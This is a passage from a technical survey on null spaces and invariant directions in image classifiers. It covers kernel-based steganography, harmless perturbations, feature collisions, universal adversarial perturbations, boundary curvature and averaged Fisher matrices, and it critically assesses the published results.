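Li and Short used the kernel for steganography, the practice of concealing a message inside something that looks ordinary. Their classifier for MNIST digits has 784 inputs, hidden layers of 32 and 16 ReLU units, and 10 outputs, so its first layer has a 752-dimensional kernel. Given a cover image C and a hidden image H, they proceed as follows:

1. Find a basis for the kernel of W₁ by singular value decomposition.
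2. Project C onto the kernel and keep the projection, C₀.
3. Subtract from H its own projection onto the kernel and keep the remainder, H₁.
4. Form the new image S = 0.2·H₁ + αC₀, with α between 0 and 1 chosen so that all pixel values stay in range.

The kernel part of S has no effect, so W₁S = 0.2·W₁H, and the network gives the same output for S as for H at a fifth of its normal contrast. Li and Short trained the network on both normal and faded digits to make that output reliable, and it classified 99.78 percent of the faded training images correctly. They restricted the experiment to 50,000 images that the network classified correctly in both forms.

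In their examples, S looks like the cover digit to a person, while the network predicts the hidden digit with high confidence. The algebra guarantees this prediction for any hidden image in the restricted set, whatever the cover shows. The cover can remain recognisable because only 32 of the 784 dimensions affect the network.

In a similar experiment with a vision transformer, Liu and colleagues overlaid a conference logo on photographs, using only kernel directions of the patch embedding. Every predicted class stayed the same, and the confidence changed by about 0.0001.

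### Changes of any size

In *Contrasting Adversarial Perturbations*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) call changes to an input that leave a network's output exactly the same "harmless perturbations". If a linear layer has more inputs (n) than outputs (m) and the rows of its weight matrix are linearly independent, the harmless perturbations form a subspace of n − m dimensions. Chen and colleagues checked this dimension on several architectures, varying the stride of the first convolution (the distance between successive filter positions) to change the size of its output.

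If a layer's matrix A has no kernel, every nonzero change to the layer's input changes its output. In that case, Chen and colleagues look for the "least harmful" direction, the unit vector v that minimizes ‖Av‖, which is the eigenvector of AᵀA with the smallest eigenvalue. They compared how different changes affect the outputs of a ResNet-50 for CIFAR-10. The table gives the root-mean-square change in the outputs at the smallest step size and at one 32 times larger.

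| Change to the image | Smallest step | 32 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless | 3.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ | 8.6 × 10⁻¹⁵ |
| Least harmful | 0.0003 | 0.0105 |
| Gaussian noise | 0.12 | 5.0 |
| Adversarial | 6.2 | 11.3 |

The values in the first row are rounding errors. The effect of the least harmful direction is small but grows roughly in proportion to the step, so this direction is only approximately invariant. Unlike the invariance of a locally null direction, however, this approximate invariance holds at every input. A step of length a always changes the first layer's output by a‖Av‖, so if the later layers change no logit by more than L per unit of change in that output, the step changes no logit by more than La‖Av‖.

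Chen and colleagues also work out the changes that nonlinear layers remove. A ReLU unit that receives a negative number z still outputs zero if that number falls by any amount or rises by up to −z. These changes depend on the input, so they enlarge the set of harmless changes at a particular image but not the global null space.

Chen and colleagues propose using harmless perturbations to protect privacy. A user could add a large one to a photograph before sending it to a company's server, which would compute the same prediction as for the original. Chen and colleagues argue that nobody can recover the photograph uniquely, because infinitely many images differ from the altered one by a vector in the kernel. But the part of the photograph outside the kernel remains intact, and anyone who knows W₁ can extract it. Combined with knowledge of what photographs usually look like, that part might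 reveal a great deal. The harmless perturbations also altered the images more than Gaussian noise that lowered accuracy by 32 percentage points according to one similarity measure, but less according to another.

Ozbulak and colleagues study the same effect, which they call feature collisions. Two different inputs collide at a layer if they produce the same activations there, and therefore the same prediction. Their Null-space search adds a multiple of a kernel vector of the first layer to an image. Collisions at a later layer are harder to construct because adding a kernel vector of that layer to an activation vector may give a vector that no input produces. Even if such an input exists, finding it requires solving a nonlinear equation.

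The construction is sound for vision transformers, because each patch can change separately, but it is doubtful for convolutions. The first layer of ResNet-50 applies 64 filters to windows of 7 × 7 × 3 = 147 numbers, and Ozbulak and colleagues report an 84-dimensional kernel for this filter matrix. They fill the image with copies of a kernel vector, but the windows overlap, and a window that straddles two copies generally contains a pattern outside the kernel. The whole layer turns 150,528 numbers into 802,816, so the rank-nullity theorem doesn't guarantee a null direction for the image. The argument from the filter matrix therefore doesn't explain the identical output that they report for a ResNet-50 example.

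Adding a kernel vector to an adversarial image leaves the wrong prediction in place, so each such image belongs to an infinite family. Ozbulak and colleagues conclude that the adversarial risk is worse than researchers thought. Chen and colleagues conclude that the size of a perturbation is not decisive, which is too strong, because they also prove that the shortest perturbation in each family is the one perpendicular to the kernel. Any kernel component lengthens the perturbation without changing the prediction, so an attacker with a limit on Euclidean length gains nothing from it. A large family could still help an attacker evade a defence that compares new images with known adversarial ones.

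### Noise that a vision transformer nearly ignores

Liu and colleagues also looked for changes with little effect beyond the first layer. They add one noise vector v to the patch embeddings of every image, and adjust it by gradient descent to minimise

E‖logits(u + v) − logits(u)‖ − λ ln‖v‖

where u stands for an image's embeddings and E for the average over images. The second term rewards longer vectors, since v = 0 would otherwise be the best solution. This relaxes the definition of the global null space in two ways, because the logits may change a little and the average covers only images from a dataset.

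The noise was learned on about 9,500 images from ten ImageNet classes and tested on about 4,000 others. It had little effect on the predictions, but shuffling the vector's entries, which keeps its length and changes its direction, made it much more damaging. So the model is insensitive to noise in particular directions rather than to noise of that size in general. Shortened copies of the learned vectors and mixtures of two of them also had little effect, but in a true null space, vectors of any length would have no effect.

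Liu and colleagues also prove that exactly null noise exists for an attention layer whose weights meet certain conditions. The proof covers only the outputs of the attention heads. A standard transformer block adds its input to those outputs, so the noise would still reach the next layer.

They then fine-tuned pretrained models to increase this tolerance, in 20 rounds:

1. Start with large random noise and adjust it until the mean squared change in the output probabilities falls below 0.03.
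2. Train the model for 40 steps on both clean and noisy embeddings, with the correct labels.

For ViT-small, accuracy on ordinary ImageNet images rose from 74.2 to 77.5 percent. The next table shows the model's results on harder tests, before and after four kinds of fine-tuning. FGSM changes each pixel by up to 1/255 in the direction that increases the loss, DamageNet is a collection of ready-made adversarial images, and ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs. The columns for these three tests and for sketches give accuracy in percent. ImageNet-C contains images with noise, blur or simulated weather, and its column gives an error score, so lower is better.

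| Fine-tuning of ViT-small | FGSM | DamageNet | ImageNet-V2 | Sketches | ImageNet-C error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 13.8 | 29.8 | 62.5 | 14.3 | 71.1 |
| Random noise | 23.2 | 29.6 | 62.2 | 14.8 | 54.7 |
| Learned noise | 26.0 | 32.4 | 66.5 | 25.7 | 56.0 |
| Adversarial training (Madry) | 39.4 | 49.9 | 58.9 | 21.4 | 81.7 |
| Adversarial training (TRADES) | 38.9 | 36.3 | 63.4 | 26.4 | 73.1 |

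Random noise gave about three quarters of learned noise's gain on FGSM and did slightly better than learned noise on ImageNet-C. The clearest evidence for learned noise comes from ImageNet-V2 and the sketches, where random noise hardly helped. Adversarial training still did much better than learned noise on FGSM, even though the attack was weak. For a ViT-base model already trained with another form of adversarial training, learned noise raised the average score over all tests only from 43.4 to 43.6.

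During fine-tuning, the norm of the noise that met the 0.03 threshold increased, and so did the robustness scores. Liu and colleagues take this as support for their view that a larger approximate null space makes a model more robust. But fine-tuning could have raised both without one causing the other.

### The null space of the final layer

A classifier's last layer is also linear. It multiplies a feature vector h by a matrix W to produce the logits. For ResNet50, h has 2,048 entries and there are 1,000 logits, so the kernel of W has at least 1,048 dimensions. Adding any vector in this kernel to h leaves every logit the same.

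Yadid, Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Make it SING*, developed a method for describing what this kernel contains. SING (Semantic Interpretation of the Null-space Geometry) removes the kernel part of h, which leaves the logits unchanged. It then uses a linear map to translate the features before and after removal into the embedding space of CLIP, the model that matches images with captions. Two angles summarise the difference:

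- The image score is the angle between the two translated vectors, and measures the overall change in content.
- The attribute score is the change in the angle to a text such as "an image of a jellyfish", and measures the change in content related to that text.

Yadid and colleagues consider a high image score desirable because a classifier should tolerate changes in background or pose. A large attribute score for the correct class means the kernel contains information about the class, which they call leakage. Among five ImageNet classifiers, DINO-ViT, a vision transformer pretrained without labels, had the highest ratio of image score to attribute score. Its attribute scores were typically below 1 degree. ResNet50's were larger and varied more between classes, with especially high values for porcupines and sports cars.

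Another test moved the features of sports cars within the kernel towards the text for a jellyfish until the image score reached 40 degrees. The attribute score was then 12.0 degrees for ResNet50 and 5.0 degrees for DINO-ViT.

Part of this difference may come from the sizes of the kernels. The paper's code sets the feature length for DINO-ViT to 1,024 by default. With 1,000 classes, this would guarantee a kernel of only 24 dimensions. Removing so few dimensions would usually change the features less, and steering within them would offer fewer ways to approach a given text. Leakage also doesn't necessarily cause errors, because the rest of h may contain the same information about the class.

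The pictures in the study illustrate the altered features, but they have not been shown to produce the same logits. A generator made them from the translated vectors, and feeding them back into the classifier could give different features. Some altered features may not correspond to any image, because ResNet50's features are averages of ReLU outputs and so are never negative, whereas removing the kernel part can make some entries negative.

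The kernel of W is fixed in feature space, but the changes to an image that move h along this kernel depend on the image, because the Jacobian of the features, Jₕ(x), generally varies with x. A small step v from x has no effect on the logits when Jₕ(x)v lies in the kernel of W.

Suppose the logit difference is again s = x₁x₂, the features are h₁ = x₁x₂ and h₂ = x₁, and the final layer computes s = h₁. Changing h₂ alone never affects the prediction, so the final layer has a null direction. However, the input change that produces this feature change depends on the starting point. Raising h₂ by 1 while keeping h₁ fixed moves the input from (1, 1) to (2, 0.5), a change of (1, −0.5). The same feature change moves the input from (2, 0.5) to about (3, 0.33), a change of about (1, −0.17). Repeating the first input change from (2, 0.5) would instead lead to (3, 0) and lower s from 1 to 0. The global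 null space of the whole network contains only the zero vector, because no fixed nonzero direction keeps x₁x₂ constant from every starting point.

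## Why most invariant directions depend on the input

When the logit difference is x₁x₂, every input has a null direction, but no null direction is shared by all inputs. A counting argument suggests that the same is true of most large image classifiers, even though each image has about 150,000 null dimensions.

### The intersection argument

Let S(x) be the sensitive subspace at x, which is the span of the gradients of the log probabilities.

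1. S(x) has at most C − 1 dimensions, which leaves at least d − (C − 1) null dimensions perpendicular to it.
2. A direction with no effect at any input lies in the null space of every input. It is therefore perpendicular to all the sensitive subspaces and to their combined span.
3. Each new input adds at most C − 1 dimensions to the combined span. If the subspaces are in general position, meaning that they overlap no more than their dimensions force them to, each input adds exactly its own number of dimensions until the input space is full.
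4. Once the combined span fills the input space, only the zero vector is perpendicular to it, and no common null direction remains.

At ImageNet size, the directions that affect the output at 150 inputs together span at most 150 × 999 = 149,850 dimensions, so at least 678 of the 150,528 input dimensions are null at all 150 inputs. One more input can remove those. The table gives the smallest number of inputs that can leave no common null direction.

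| Dataset | d | C − 1 | Inputs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 9 | 88 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 9 | 342 |
| CIFAR-100 | 3,072 | 99 | 32 |
| ImageNet | 150,528 | 999 | 151 |

The argument is linear algebra apart from its assumption that the subspaces are in general position. Randomly drawn subspaces are in general position with probability one, but the gradients of a trained network are not random. In a linear classifier, S(x) is the same at every input, so the combined span never exceeds C − 1 dimensions. In the MNIST classifier that Li and Short used, the first-layer kernel limits the span to 32 dimensions. In a ReLU network, two images in the same linear region have the same null space, so the argument holds only if the 151 images come from different regions.

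Testing a finite set of inputs can prove that no common null direction exists, because one exception is enough to rule a direction out. Proving that one exists requires a structural reason, such as a direction that the first layer's weights map to zero, because an untested input might be an exception.

General position also doesn't determine how large the gradients are in each direction. The gradients at 151 images could span the whole input space even if nearly all their length lay in a few hundred dimensions. The remaining directions would then affect the output only slightly at some images, and with a practical tolerance they might still count as ignored everywhere. Only measurements on trained networks can show whether this happens.

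### A ReLU network with no common null direction

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show that null directions can change from one input to the next. Let the logit difference be

s = max(0, x₁) + max(0, x₂)

The first layer multiplies the input by the identity matrix, so its kernel contains only the zero vector.

| Input | Gradient of s | Null directions |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 1) | (1, 1) | Multiples of (1, −1) |
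| (1, −1) | (1, 0) | Multiples of (0, 1) |
| (−1, 1) | (0, 1) | Multiples of (1, 0) |
| (−1, −1) | (0, 0) | All |

A step of t·(1, −1) from (1, 1) leads to (1 + t, 1 − t), and s stays at 2 as long as |t| ≤ 1. At (1, −1), a small step along the same vector changes s from 1 to 1 + t. No nonzero direction is null at both inputs.

### Stabilisers and null fibres

Bradshaw (2026), in *What Your Model Threw Away and Why You'll Want It Back*, names the two kinds of invariance and extends them to transformations such as rotations. The null fibre at x is the set of transformations that leave the output for x unchanged. The stabiliser is the set of transformations that do this for every input, so it is the intersection of all the null fibres.

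The null fibre can be large even when the stabiliser contains only the identity, the transformation that does nothing. Rotations in space form a three-dimensional family, and keeping one output number constant removes one dimension. For a smooth network with one output, a two-dimensional family of rotations therefore leaves the output unchanged at a typical input, though there may be no rotation except the identity that does so at every input.

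If the transformations add vectors to the input, the null fibre at x corresponds to the level set through x. The stabiliser then contains the global null space but can be larger. Suppose a network has two inputs and s = cos(x₁). Adding 2π to x₁ never changes s, so this step belongs to the stabiliser. The global null space requires invariance for every step size, and adding π to x₁ usually changes s, so the first axis isn't in the global null space.

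In a ReLU network, the null fibre at every input contains the kernel of the first weight matrix, and usually much more. Bradshaw also claims in his introduction that the two are equal at every input, but the two-unit example refutes this. Its kernel contains only the zero vector, while its null fibre at (1, 1) includes every step t·(1, −1) with |t| ≤ 1. The claim also conflicts with Bradshaw's dimension count and with his later remark that the null fibres of nonlinear functions generally vary with the input.

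Bradshaw tested whether a transformation that leaves a network's prediction unchanged at one input also does so at another. He trained a network to predict the energies of molecules from their atomic coordinates and, for 500 reference molecules, stored rotations that left the prediction unchanged. For each test molecule, he then applied the rotation stored for the nearest reference molecule. The median change in the prediction was 314 electronvolts, while the predictions spanned a range of 8,275 electronvolts. The change was no smaller for test molecules closer to their reference.

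The same procedure worked better on handwritten digits painted onto a sphere. This test used 200 reference digits and transformations that stretch one part of the sphere and shrink another. The stored transformation preserved the predicted label for 51.5 percent of test digits, compared with 11 percent for random transformations of the same size. Among the quarter of test digits closest to their reference, it preserved the label for 84 percent.

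Bradshaw attributes the contrast between the two experiments entirely to how densely the references cover the data. But the experiments also use different criteria, since a label can stay the same under a change that would count as an error in a predicted energy. The digit results alone do suggest that transformations the network ignores for one input carry over better to similar inputs.

Bradshaw trained two molecule networks that differed only in their random starting weights. Rotations that left one network's prediction unchanged shifted the other's by a median of 401 electronvolts, about as much as random rotations did.

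*A Nonlinear Singular Value Theory for Neural Networks* (Brown, Muñoz and colleagues, 2026) also defines null sets separately for each input. It represents a network as a nonlinear map that preserves the length of its input, followed by a linear layer. The nonlinear map can turn the same perturbation in different directions at different inputs, so the linear layer may remove it at one input but not at another.

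### What changes between inputs

The formula F(x) = J(x)ᵀ(diag(p) − ppᵀ)J(x) contains two quantities that depend on the input, the probabilities and the Jacobian.

The probabilities affect which directions are nearly null, but not the exact null space. Suppose a linear classifier has the logits x₁, x₂ and 0. At (10, 10), the third class has a probability of 0.00002, so raising x₁ and x₂ together barely changes the output distribution. For v = (1, 1)/√2, vᵀFv is 0.000011. At (0, −10), the first and third classes each have a probability of about 0.5, and vᵀFv for the same direction is 0.125, about 11,000 times as large. The nearly null direction there is (0, 1).

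In a ReLU network, the Jacobian depends on which units are active. Within a linear region of a plain network with L layers,

J(x) = W_L D_{L−1}(x) ⋯ D₁(x) W₁

where each Dᵢ(x) is a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every active unit and a 0 for every inactive one. Crossing a kink switches at least one of these entries, which can tilt the null space. Only W₁ acts before all the switches, so only its kernel is certain to stay null.

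In transformers, attention also makes invariant directions depend on the input. An attention layer computes weighted averages of vectors from different image patches or words, and the weights depend on the input. If a patch gets a weight near zero, changing it has little effect on the averages unless the change also raises its weight. In another image, the patch at the same position may get most of the weight. Attention weights vary continuously, so the Jacobian can change with every small change to the input.

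We can know how many directions matter at each input without knowing whether they are the same from one input to the next. Chung and Kim found that the pretrained image encoders CLIP, DINOv2 and MAE concentrate their sensitivity in a few directions, while a fourth, Barlow Twins, responds more evenly. Singular values measure only how strong the responses are, so an encoder could respond mainly to three directions at each image and to a different three each time.

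### Why symmetry does not give a common direction

The pixel direction of a small rotation differs from one image to another, and the same is true of a small shift. Let I(u) be the brightness of an image at position u along a line. Shifting the image by a small distance a gives

I(u − a) ≈ I(u) − a·I′(u)

so a small shift adds a multiple of the brightness slope I′(u). This slope is the tangent vector of the shift at that image. If the network's output is the same for all shifted copies, its rate of change along I′(u) is zero, and I′(u) is a null direction. Images with different slopes have different null directions.

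In 1992, Patrice Simard and colleagues trained networks with Tangent Prop, a method that penalises a network for responding to small steps along the tangent vectors of chosen transformations. It needs a separate tangent vector for each training image.

For example, take images of the form a·sin(u) + b·cos(u), and let the logit difference be s = a² + b², the squared amplitude of the wave. Shifting the wave doesn't change s. At the image sin(u), the tangent vector of the shift is cos(u). Adding t·cos(u) changes s from 1 to 1 + t², so the first-order change is zero and the direction is null. At the image cos(u), adding the same t·cos(u) changes s from 1 to (1 + t)², and cos(u) is now the most sensitive direction.

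A full shift also traces a curve through the space of images instead of a straight line. In this example, the shifted copies lie on the circle a² + b² = 1.

*Stretching Beyond the Obvious* (2025) reports strongly curved invariances in a trained convolutional network. The method starts from an image that strongly activates one unit and searches for very different images that preserve the unit's response. Two estimates of the resulting set's dimension differed by a factor of about ten. The higher came from principal component analysis, which counts the flat dimensions that the images span together. The lower came from an estimate based on each image's two nearest neighbours, which measures how many dimensions the set has locally.

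The two counts should be similar on a flat subspace. But nearest-neighbour estimates tend to be too low with few points in many dimensions, so the factor of ten may overstate the curvature. The experiment also measures the responses of single units, not the predictive distribution.

### Universal perturbations

Trained networks nevertheless share some of their sensitive directions across images. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, showed that one fixed perturbation can change a network's labels for most photographs. Their algorithm works as follows:

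1. Start with v = 0.
2. Take an image x from a training set. If x + v still has the same label as x, find the smallest extra step that changes the label, and add it to v.
3. If v is now longer than a chosen limit, shorten it to fit.
4. Go on to the next image, and pass through the set repeatedly until v changes enough labels.

"Universal adversarial perturbations" used 10,000 training images to build one perturbation for each of six ImageNet classifiers from the mid-2010s, and tested the perturbations on 50,000 other images. Each perturbation changed pixel values by at most 10 on a scale from 0 to 255, and altered the predicted label for between 78 and 94 percent of the images, depending on the classifier. For GoogLeNet, a perturbation built from only 500 images still altered more than 30 percent of the labels.

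In CaffeNet, an early ImageNet classifier, a universal perturbation of length 2,000 changed 85 percent of the labels, whereas random vectors of that length changed 10 percent. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues estimate that random noise must have a length of about 20,000 to change most labels. A universal perturbation would need to be about that long too if the decision boundaries near different images had unrelated orientations.

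To compare the decision boundaries near different images, researchers computed the smallest label-changing step for each of many images. This step meets the boundary at a right angle, so it gives the normal there. They scaled the normals to unit length and made them the columns of a matrix. The singular values of this matrix fell quickly, while those of a matrix of random vectors fell slowly. The normals therefore lie largely in a subspace with far fewer dimensions than the input space.

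A random vector of length 2,000 from the span of the first 100 singular vectors changed the labels of 38 percent of new images, compared with 10 percent for vectors from the whole input space. Along any given direction in a 100-dimensional subspace, a random vector from that subspace typically has a component about 39 times as large as that of an equally long random vector from all 150,000 dimensions.

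This is good evidence that sensitive directions partly coincide, but 100 dimensions do not contain every direction the network responds to. Universal perturbations for a single network were also diverse. Five computed for GoogLeNet were nearly perpendicular to one another, with normalised inner products of at most 0.1.

Some sensitivity also carried over between networks. A perturbation built for VGG-19 changed 54 to 74 percent of the other five classifiers' labels. This is compatible with Bradshaw's result for two molecule networks, since two networks can share some sensitive directions without being invariant to exactly the same changes.

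Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2017), in *Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations*, asked whether shared normals alone could explain such small perturbations. They proved that if the boundary near each image is flat and the normals lie in m dimensions, some perturbation of length proportional to √m changes the labels of most images when it is either added or subtracted. For a linear classifier, m is one less than the number of classes. For deep networks, they report that the normals typically need more dimensions than there are classes, which makes the bound too loose to explain the small perturbations.

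This finding is also relevant to general position, because it shows that the sensitive subspace varies with the input. Each boundary normal lies in the sensitive subspace at its boundary point. If that subspace were the same at every input, all the normals would fit into C − 1 dimensions, but they span more. The smooth MNIST networks that failed Tron and Fioresi's condition for leaves are further evidence, since a network whose sensitive subspace is the same at all nearby inputs would meet that condition.

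### Shared curved directions

The 2017 analysis goes on to explain universal perturbations by curvature. Let H be the Hessian of a logit difference s, the matrix of its second derivatives. After a small step of length t along v,

∇s(x + t·v) ≈ ∇s(x) + t·Hv

so the curvature along v determines how the gradient changes. If Hv = 0, the gradient stays the same to this order. If Hv is large, the sensitive direction can turn quickly.

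In *Classification regions of deep neural networks*, Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues (2017) measured the curvature of the decision boundary in two convolutional networks for CIFAR-10, LeNet and NiN. At boundary points near 1,000 test images, the boundary was almost flat in most directions and strongly curved in a few. They then used singular value decomposition to find shared directions among the most curved ones near 100 training images. Near images they had not used for this, the LeNet boundary was much more curved along the leading shared directions than along random ones.

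They kept the first 200 shared directions. In LeNet, noise inside this 200-dimensional subspace changed many more labels than noise of the same length perpendicular to it. The next table shows how much of each vector's length lies inside the subspace.

| Vector | LeNet | NiN |
|---|---|---|
| Random noise | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Difference between two images | 0.10 | 0.09 |
| Brightness slope of an image | 0.22 | 0.24 |
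| Adversarial perturbation | 0.64 | 0.60 |

The value for random noise is the chance level, √(200/3,072). Squaring the values in the last row shows that only about 41 and 36 percent of the squared length of an adversarial perturbation lies inside the subspace. Because most of it lies outside, Fawzi and colleagues go too far when they conclude that the network has learned to be invariant to perturbations there.

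They also take the low values for brightness slopes as a sign of invariance to small geometric deformations. Brightness slopes are the tangent vectors of small shifts, so it is reasonable to expect this invariance, but the values of 0.22 and 0.24 are barely below the chance level of 0.25.

The measured curvatures outside the 200-dimensional subspace were only close to zero, and small changes in a gradient can add up over the long distance between two images. If the Hessians of all the logit differences instead produced only vectors inside that subspace at every input, moving from one image to another would change each gradient only within those 200 dimensions. With ten classes, all the sensitive subspaces would then fit into 9 + 200 = 209 dimensions, leaving 2,863 dimensions null at every input.

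Curvature does explain why some fixed directions change the labels of so many inputs. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues averaged the Hessians near 100 training images and drew random vectors from the span of the leading eigenvectors. These vectors changed nearly 85 percent of LeNet's labels on new images, at a fifth of the length ordinary random noise must have to change most labels. Their earlier algorithm needed at least 2,000 training images to reach a similar rate.

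The curved directions in these studies are tangent to the boundary, so at the boundary point they are null for the logit difference between the two tied classes. Strong curvature ends this invariance after a short step. A direction can therefore be null at a point and still be among the most damaging for a step of moderate length.

### Directions linked to classes

In *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Adversaries?*, Jetley, Lord and Torr (2018) linked the curved directions to individual classes. For each class, they averaged the Hessians at points on the boundary between that class and others. Adding or subtracting a large enough multiple of a strongly positively curved direction moved most images into the class, while negatively curved directions moved images out of it. For example, one diamond-stripe pattern made a CIFAR-10 network classify a picture of a deer as a frog.

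Along such a direction, the class score curves had nearly the same shape for most images and differed mainly in height. Along flat directions, the scores hardly changed over a wide range of step lengths. This comes closer to testing shared invariance than the earlier measurements did, because it uses finite steps and many images. But the published curves summarise class scores, and nearly flat curves do not establish exact invariance.

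Similar response curves also do not imply similar null directions. In the two-unit example, the curve of s against x₁ has the same shape for every x₂, shifted up by max(0, x₂), but the null direction is (1, −1) at (1, 1) and (0, 1) at (1, −1). The null direction depends on the slope of each curve at the current input, and different inputs lie at different points on the curves.

Jetley and colleagues also removed directions from the images, and in many cases a network needed only a few strongly curved directions to classify images almost as well as before. They also shrank ImageNet images from 227 by 227 pixels to 100 by 100 and enlarged them again, which discards about 80 percent of the dimensions. The accuracy of AlexNet, another early classifier, fell only from 57.75 to 48.1 percent.

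AlexNet can still respond strongly to the discarded dimensions when an attacker adds detail along them. Resizing reduced the average length of the images by 3 percent but that of adversarial perturbations by 41 percent. Photographs contain little of the fine detail that resizing removes, so losing it barely lowers accuracy. The effect of removing a direction from real images therefore depends on both how sensitive the network is to that direction and how much the images vary along it.

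### Averaging the Fisher matrix over inputs

A more direct way to look for common null directions is to average the Fisher matrix over many inputs:

F̄ = E[F(x)]

The leading eigenvectors of F̄ span an active subspace, a term from the study of functions with many inputs. For a unit vector v, vᵀF̄v is the average sensitivity along v. No F(x) has a negative eigenvalue, so sensitivities at different inputs cannot cancel in the average. An eigenvector of F̄ with eigenvalue zero is therefore null at essentially every input in the distribution being averaged over.

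For the two-unit example, give the four inputs in the table equal weight and leave out the factor for confidence. The average of the gradient outer products is

[0.5 0.25; 0.25 0.5]

The average matrix has eigenvalues 0.75 along (1, 1) and 0.25 along (1, −1). Each individual matrix has rank 0 or 1, but the average has rank 2, which confirms that no direction is null at every input. The direction (1, −1) is null at half the inputs but still has a substantial average sensitivity.

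A small eigenvalue of F̄ also limits how many inputs can be highly sensitive along the corresponding eigenvector v. By Markov's inequality, if the average sensitivity along v is 0.0001, at most 1 percent of inputs can have a sensitivity of 0.01 or more. Such a direction is nearly null for most inputs, though it may matter a great deal for rare ones.

For networks with one output, Movahedi, Orvieto and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Geometric Inductive Biases of Deep Networks*, averaged the outer products of input gradients over random Gaussian inputs and random starting weights. Before training, this average was the same in every direction for fully connected networks, but it varied by direction for convolutional networks and vision transformers. For ResNets, it was close to low rank.

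They hypothesise that training changes this average mainly along directions the architecture already favours. In one test, two classes formed concentric circles in a plane within a high-dimensional input space, with noise in all other dimensions. Fully connected networks could learn to separate the classes for any orientation of the plane, but ResNet18 seldom generalised when the orientation was random.

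In another test, Movahedi and colleagues gave CIFAR images artificial labels that depended on the component along a single direction. All the networks reached 100 percent accuracy on the training images. Accuracy on new images was lower when the architecture and data favoured that direction less, because the networks memorised the training images using other directions.

They also compared removing disfavoured directions with removing random directions that carried a similar share of the images' variance. After retraining, removing the disfavoured directions reduced accuracy less. Matching the variance avoids the main problem with the resizing experiment, so this is better evidence that an architecture can make the same directions less useful at every input.

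The evidence concerns approximate invariance, which Movahedi and colleagues describe as a spectrum of gradually smaller changes. They average over many networks, so their result applies to an architecture and does not show which directions a particular trained network ignores. For the experiments on real images, they removed the normalisation layers that ResNets and vision transformers normally contain.

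### From shared sensitivity to shared invariance

Suppose a single m-dimensional subspace contains the sensitive subspaces of all inputs. Then the d − m dimensions perpendicular to it are null at every input. For CIFAR-10 with m = 200, there are 2,872 of these shared dimensions. At each image, at least 191 dimensions inside the subspace are also null, and these can differ between images. Most null directions would therefore not depend on the input.

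The conclusion requires every gradient to lie entirely inside the subspace. If each gradient has even a small component outside it, and that component points in a different direction for each image, the common null space can shrink to the zero vector. Suppose 99 percent of a gradient's squared length lies inside the 200 dimensions and the other 1 percent is spread evenly over the remaining 2,872. The average squared slope per dimension is then about 1,400 times larger inside than outside. The outside directions would closely approximate common null directions, although none has to be exactly null at every input.

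The measurements by Fawzi and colleagues suggest a much smaller contrast. If adversarial perturbations are used as a proxy for gradients, about 41 percent of their squared length lies inside the subspace for LeNet and 36 percent for NiN. The average squared slope per dimension is then only about 10 times larger inside the subspace than outside for LeNet, and about 8 times larger for NiN. Noise outside the subspace is less harmful, but a direction that doesn't affect a network's output at one image still has to be tested at other images.

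These numbers were computed on small networks of the 2010s, with one direction per image. A stronger test would compute all C − 1 sensitive directions at several hundred images for a current network, weight them by their eigenvalues, combine them into one matrix, and examine its singular values. Singular values of exactly zero would correspond to directions that are null at all tested images, while a long tail of small positive values would mean that the shared invariance is only approximate.

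## Sensitivity to small changes and adversarial examples

A classifier has at least 149,529 null dimensions at any ImageNet photograph, yet a change too faint to see can alter its prediction. Both are possible because an attacker chooses the direction of the change rather than picking one at random.

Suppose a two-class network takes 224-by-224 colour images, and its logit difference s has a slope of either 0.01 or −0.01 with respect to each of the 150,528 input numbers. For some image s = 5, a confidence of 99.3 percent. Changing every input number by 1/255, a single brightness level, with random signs typically moves s by 0.01 × √150,528/255 = 0.015. If each change instead has the opposite sign to its slope, the effects add up and s falls by 0.01 × 150,528/255 = 5.9, which gives the other class a probability of 71 percent. Both changes have a Euclidean length of 1.52.

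### Average and worst-case sensitivity

The same comparison works for any classifier. The squared entries of a random unit vector v add up to 1 and all have the same average, so each averages 1/d. Products of two different entries average zero, because their signs are independent. The average of vvᵀ is therefore the identity matrix divided by d, and the average sensitivity along a random direction is

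E[vᵀFv] = trace(F)/d

where the trace is the sum of the eigenvalues. At most C − 1 eigenvalues are nonzero, so the largest, λ₁, is at least trace(F)/(C − 1). Unless F is zero, it follows that

λ₁ / E[vᵀFv] ≥ d/(C − 1)

For a classifier with d input dimensions and C classes, a small step in the worst direction produces a KL divergence at least d/(C − 1) times the average for random steps of the same length. KL divergence grows with the square of the step length, so random steps must be at least √(d/(C − 1)) times as long to produce the same divergence on average.

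| Dataset | KL ratio, at least | Length ratio, at least | Length ratio if one eigenvalue dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 87 | 9.3 | 28 |
| CIFAR-10 | 341 | 18 | 55 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31 | 5.6 | 55 |
| ImageNet | 151 | 12 | 388 |

A network reaches the minimum ratio only if all its nonzero eigenvalues are equal. In Zhang and colleagues' random-probing test on CIFAR-100, the top eigenvalue was about 230 times the largest value found with random directions, well above the guaranteed minimum of 31.

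Fawzi and Fawzi (2015) proved a similar result for labels in *Analysis of classifiers' robustness to adversarial perturbations*. For linear classifiers, robustness to random noise exceeds robustness to adversarial perturbations by a factor proportional to √d. With two classes and logit difference s = w·x + b, the shortest step to the decision boundary has length |s|/‖w‖. A random unit vector typically has a component of only about 1/√d along w, so a step in a random direction has to be about √d times as long to reach the boundary. This matches the last column of the table, since F has only one nonzero eigenvalue when there are two classes. An attacker limited to a random m-dimensional subspace needs a step about √(d/m) times the shortest one. For ImageNet images and m = 1,000, that factor is about 12.

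The ratio d/(C − 1) doesn't depend on training and doesn't measure absolute sensitivity. Dividing all of a network's logits by 1,000 makes its probabilities almost constant, but the bound on the ratio stays the same. So the dimension count explains why an attack changes the output much more than random noise of the same length, but not why such short attacks succeed.

### Finding the worst direction

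Virtual adversarial training, which Takeru Miyato and colleagues introduced in 2015, makes a network less sensitive along approximately the top eigenvector of F, the worst direction for a small step. Ordinary gradient ascent on the KL divergence can't start from a perturbation of zero, because the gradient there is zero. The method therefore starts slightly away from it:
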